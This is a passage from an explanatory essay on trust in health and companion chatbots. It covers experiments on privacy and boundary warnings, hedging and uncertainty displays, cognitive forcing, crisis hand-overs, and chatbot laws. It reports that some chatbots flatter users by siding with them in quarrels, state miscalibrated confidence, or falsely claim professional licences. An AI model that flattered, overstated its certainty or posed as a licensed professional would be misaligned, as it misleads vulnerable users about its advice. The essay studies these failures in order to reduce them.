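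Researchers asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and where to find help. They randomly assigned 192 students to each of four descriptions of the chatbot. One gave only these basic facts. Another added a privacy assurance that the chatbot would collect little personal information, protect it and explain how it was handled. A third instead added a professional-boundary warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy, crisis care or medical treatment, and that people in severe distress should contact a professional. The fourth included both the assurance and the warning.

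The students then rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores.

| Measure | Neither message | Privacy only | Boundary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the chatbot protects privacy | 3.34 | 3.92 | 3.39 | 4.04 |
| Awareness of its professional limits | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| "Calibrated trust" | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
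| Intention to use it safely | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Risk of over-reliance | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

The boundary warning lowered the risk of over-reliance and raised the intention to seek professional help, each by about half a point. The privacy assurance had much smaller effects on both. Together, the two messages raised calibrated trust by 0.64 points, more than the 0.36-point sum of their separate effects.

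"Calibrated trust" has a weaker meaning here than in Lee and See's work. Zhang and colleagues measured whether students regarded the chatbot as useful but limited. They could not compare this trust with the chatbot's reliability, because the chatbot did not exist. Students who have just read that a chatbot has limits will tend to agree that it does, so part of the effect may only show that they had read the message.

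The privacy assurance is a doubtful remedy for misplaced trust. Students found the chatbot more private because the description promised privacy, and they would have done so even if the imaginary university had been lying. The same assurance from a real company would bring trust closer to what the company deserves if the company keeps its promises, but would make misplaced trust worse if it doesn't.

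The experiment is good evidence that a boundary warning is easy to understand, but weak evidence that it changes behaviour. A vignette can show how people judge a message they have just read, but not what they would do three weeks into using a real chatbot, when the warning is no longer fresh in their minds and the chatbot has been kind to them every night. The students reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether any of them later saw a counsellor. On average they were only moderately distressed, and none had any attachment to the chatbot.

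### Answers that state their uncertainty

The man with the tablets might have phoned a pharmacist if the chatbot had written that it was unsure. Developers can train a model to express the uncertainty in its internal probabilities in words, or they can display it as a score.

How confidently an answer is worded strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on only 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". First-person hedges seem to work best. In a 404-person experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), phrases like "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than impersonal statements of uncertainty did.

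Hedging can reduce warranted trust as well as misplaced trust, depending on which answers the chatbot hedges. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and hedges on 30, all of which its user ignores. If 15 of the hedged answers are wrong, she avoids 15 errors and loses 15 good answers. Of the 70 answers she acts on, 65 (93%) are right. If the chatbot hedges at random, on average she avoids only six errors and loses 24 good answers. Of the 70 she acts on, 56 are right, which is still 80%.

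Current models often hedge in the wrong places or not at all. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested what happens when people see imperfect signals of a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from one of OpenAI's smaller models. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some uncertain words highlighted in red. A comparison group saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

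None of the displays made people more accurate. The comparison group got 65.7% of questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, differences that could easily be due to chance. Highlighting words made people agree with the model about six percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the comparison group. One participant didn't check because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

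The researchers wanted to test the uncertainty signals that models now produce, so they deliberately did not pick answers with good uncertainty scores. Better signals might be more effective. Until models have them, showing uncertainty may reassure people by making the system look as though it has already checked itself.

Links to sources are another way to show how well supported an answer is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources. But in ordinary use hardly anyone clicks the links, and Jaidka and Cai point out that hedges and citations help only people who stop to read them.

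### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make users stop and think. A program might ask the man with the tablets what he would do if he could not ask a chatbot, and show its answer only after he had typed something. He might well type "phone the pharmacist". The idea is that people who have already formed a view will compare it with the advice instead of simply accepting what they read.

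In single decisions, cognitive forcing, which prompts people to think before accepting an AI's advice, has reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). Five studies with 731 people found that explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. But in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

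Users also dislike such a step. Jaidka and Cai report that it measurably lowered satisfaction in the best-known experiment, so a company that added it to every question would annoy its customers and lose some of them.

Deciding first may also make people cling to their own mistakes. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, everyone answered before seeing the advice, then rejected well over half of the available corrections. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show that deciding first was the cause, but it does show that people who decide first can still trust advice too little.

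The method also offers little protection against flattery. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel have usually already decided that they were right, and a flattering chatbot agrees with them. Asking for their opinion first would only tell the chatbot which view to agree with.

Jaidka and Cai propose making people pause only when it matters. A chatbot might delay its answer for a few seconds when the stakes are high or the model's confidence is low, and show its sources while the user waits. It might gradually add obstacles for someone who keeps accepting answers without checking them. Users could skip some of these steps. The proposals are plausible, but Jaidka and Cai present them as ideas to test. To detect careless users, a chatbot would also have to monitor everyone's behaviour closely.

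Teaching people about AI would avoid these obstacles. But in one study, cited in Ibrahim and colleagues' paper on warning labels, a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

### Less flattering models

If warnings about flattery don't protect people, developers can train chatbots to flatter less. This makes the chatbots more trustworthy and helps even users who never read a warning. In their paper on over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest penalising unjustified certainty during training and changing how companies collect ratings from people. The warning-label study suggests that chatbots could ask questions that help a user think through a quarrel before judging it themselves.

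The best evidence of how less flattering chatbots affect users comes from the experiments described earlier, in which people were more willing to make amends if their chatbot had not taken their side. In the live-chat experiment on conflicts, the researchers controlled the flattery through written instructions to a model, so the experiment does not show how to train a chatbot that stays honest across millions of different conversations.

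Many people prefer a chatbot that flatters them, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose customers to rivals that don't. Developers could also overcorrect and make a chatbot's advice less trustworthy. A chatbot that challenges everyone would tell a woman with an abusive husband to consider his point of view.

### Handing a person in crisis to a human

A chatbot cannot visit someone who is about to harm himself, even if that person's trust in it is well calibrated. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* proposes that chatbots serve as low-intensity aids that direct people to human care when their problems are dangerous, complex or long-lasting. If software detected signs of danger, the chatbot would give a crisis number, offer to connect the user to help, or alert a trained person.

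In short tests, current models usually recognise a crisis, and most mention some route to human help. In the Therabot trial, staff also stepped in over safety concerns, but the trial did not compare users who had this protection with users who didn't. The best evidence is therefore about what chatbots write, and we do not know how many people call the helpline numbers that chatbots give them.

False alarms limit how forceful a hand-over can be. Suppose that 0.15% of users are in crisis, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, and that software catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the software would flag 1,425 of the 1,500 in crisis, but it would also flag 9,985 others. Only about one in eight flagged users would be in crisis.

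Showing a phone number to all 11,410 of them would do little harm, though some would be irritated or feel brushed off. Sending the police to all their homes would be disastrous. People who feared a police visit might also stop telling chatbots about suicidal thoughts, so the software could no longer detect those thoughts.

A system that looks for one alarming message may also react too late. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, without a single tipping point. To notice the drift, a company would have to analyse a user's conversations over time, which would leave the user with less privacy.

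### What the law requires

Legislators have chosen different targets. The table gives the main approaches.

| Rule | What it requires | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy that an AI conducts | Therapeutic misconception |
| Utah, 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are not human, protect privacy and limit advertising | False beliefs about the chatbot, and the company's conduct |
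| New York and California, 2025 | Companion apps must give reminders and have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts | Attachment and crises |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Services that imitate people must give reminders, avoid encouraging dependence and bring in a human in a crisis | Attachment and crises |
| Medical-device rules | Makers of software intended to treat illness must show that it is safe and effective | Trust in treatment and advice |

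Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for tasks such as paperwork, but not to conduct therapy with their clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. California prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence. This rule is well aimed because it removes a false reason for trust without affecting good ones. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) warns that chatbots may falsely claim professional qualifications, which gives users an illusion of expertise.

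Knox and colleagues explain that Utah's law covers only chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. The law's limits on advertising help make alignment trust more justified, because they change what the company may do as well as what the user believes.

Legislators in New York and California wanted to prevent emotional dependence on chatbots, so they required reminders that the user is talking to a machine. In doing so, they confused attachment with a mistaken belief. The reminders would work if people became dependent because they had forgotten that, but most have not forgotten. The duty to plan for suicidal users avoids this problem because it applies whether a user is attached, too trusting or neither.

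China's draft would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It goes further than the American laws by prohibiting companies from making it a design goal to replace human contact or create dependence. That addresses the cause of attachment, though a regulator may struggle to prove what a company's goal was.

Medical-device rules come closest to requiring evidence that a chatbot's advice is good. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies them according to what the maker intends the software to do. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression needs evidence, while one that sells a general assistant or a "wellness" companion mostly does not, even if millions of people use the product for depression. When its advisers met to discuss the subject in November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Knox and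 colleagues think it is uncertain whether the European Union's AI Act would treat companions as emotion-recognition systems or as general-purpose models, which face fewer limits.

Few of these rules would have helped the man with the tablets, who asked a general-purpose assistant an ordinary question. The World Health Organization did describe his problem in January 2024, when it warned that health workers and patients may overlook errors because they defer to a machine. But it gave that warning in guidance for governments and companies, which is not legally binding.

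Legislators were still proposing new laws in 2026. A bill in New York's senate would prohibit companion features that it defines as unsafe for minors. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends reintroducing chatbot legislation that targets design features rather than content, requires companies to disclose more and makes the state review each law's effects. Such reviews would be especially useful for reminders, which became compulsory before anyone had shown that they work.

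### Whether warnings and bans keep people from help

Many people turn to chatbots because they can't get help elsewhere or, as Huang and colleagues found, because they don't want to be judged. Diel and colleagues cite early reviews suggesting that chatbots have some potential as clinical tools. A warning that scares these people away, or a law that closes the service, may leave them without any help.

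There is fairly good evidence against this objection in the case of warnings. In the vignette experiment, students who read the boundary warning were slightly more willing to use the chatbot as a supplement than students who read neither message, and also more willing to see a professional. In the banner experiment, warnings about flattery made people a little less inclined to return to the chatbot, but that chatbot told everyone they were right. Neither experiment included people in severe distress, so the objection may still hold for reminders that interrupt a lonely user at a bad moment.

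The reply is weaker for bans on AI therapy. A rule against posing as a therapist deprives nobody of help, since a chatbot can be just as useful without claiming a licence it doesn't have. But a ban on AI therapy applies most clearly to companies that openly offer it, including those willing to test and supervise their programs. Someone in Illinois who cannot find a therapist can still talk to ChatGPT about her depression, though no trial supports that use and no staff supervise it. Illinois could reduce this problem by exempting supervised programs that have done better than a waiting list in a randomised trial.
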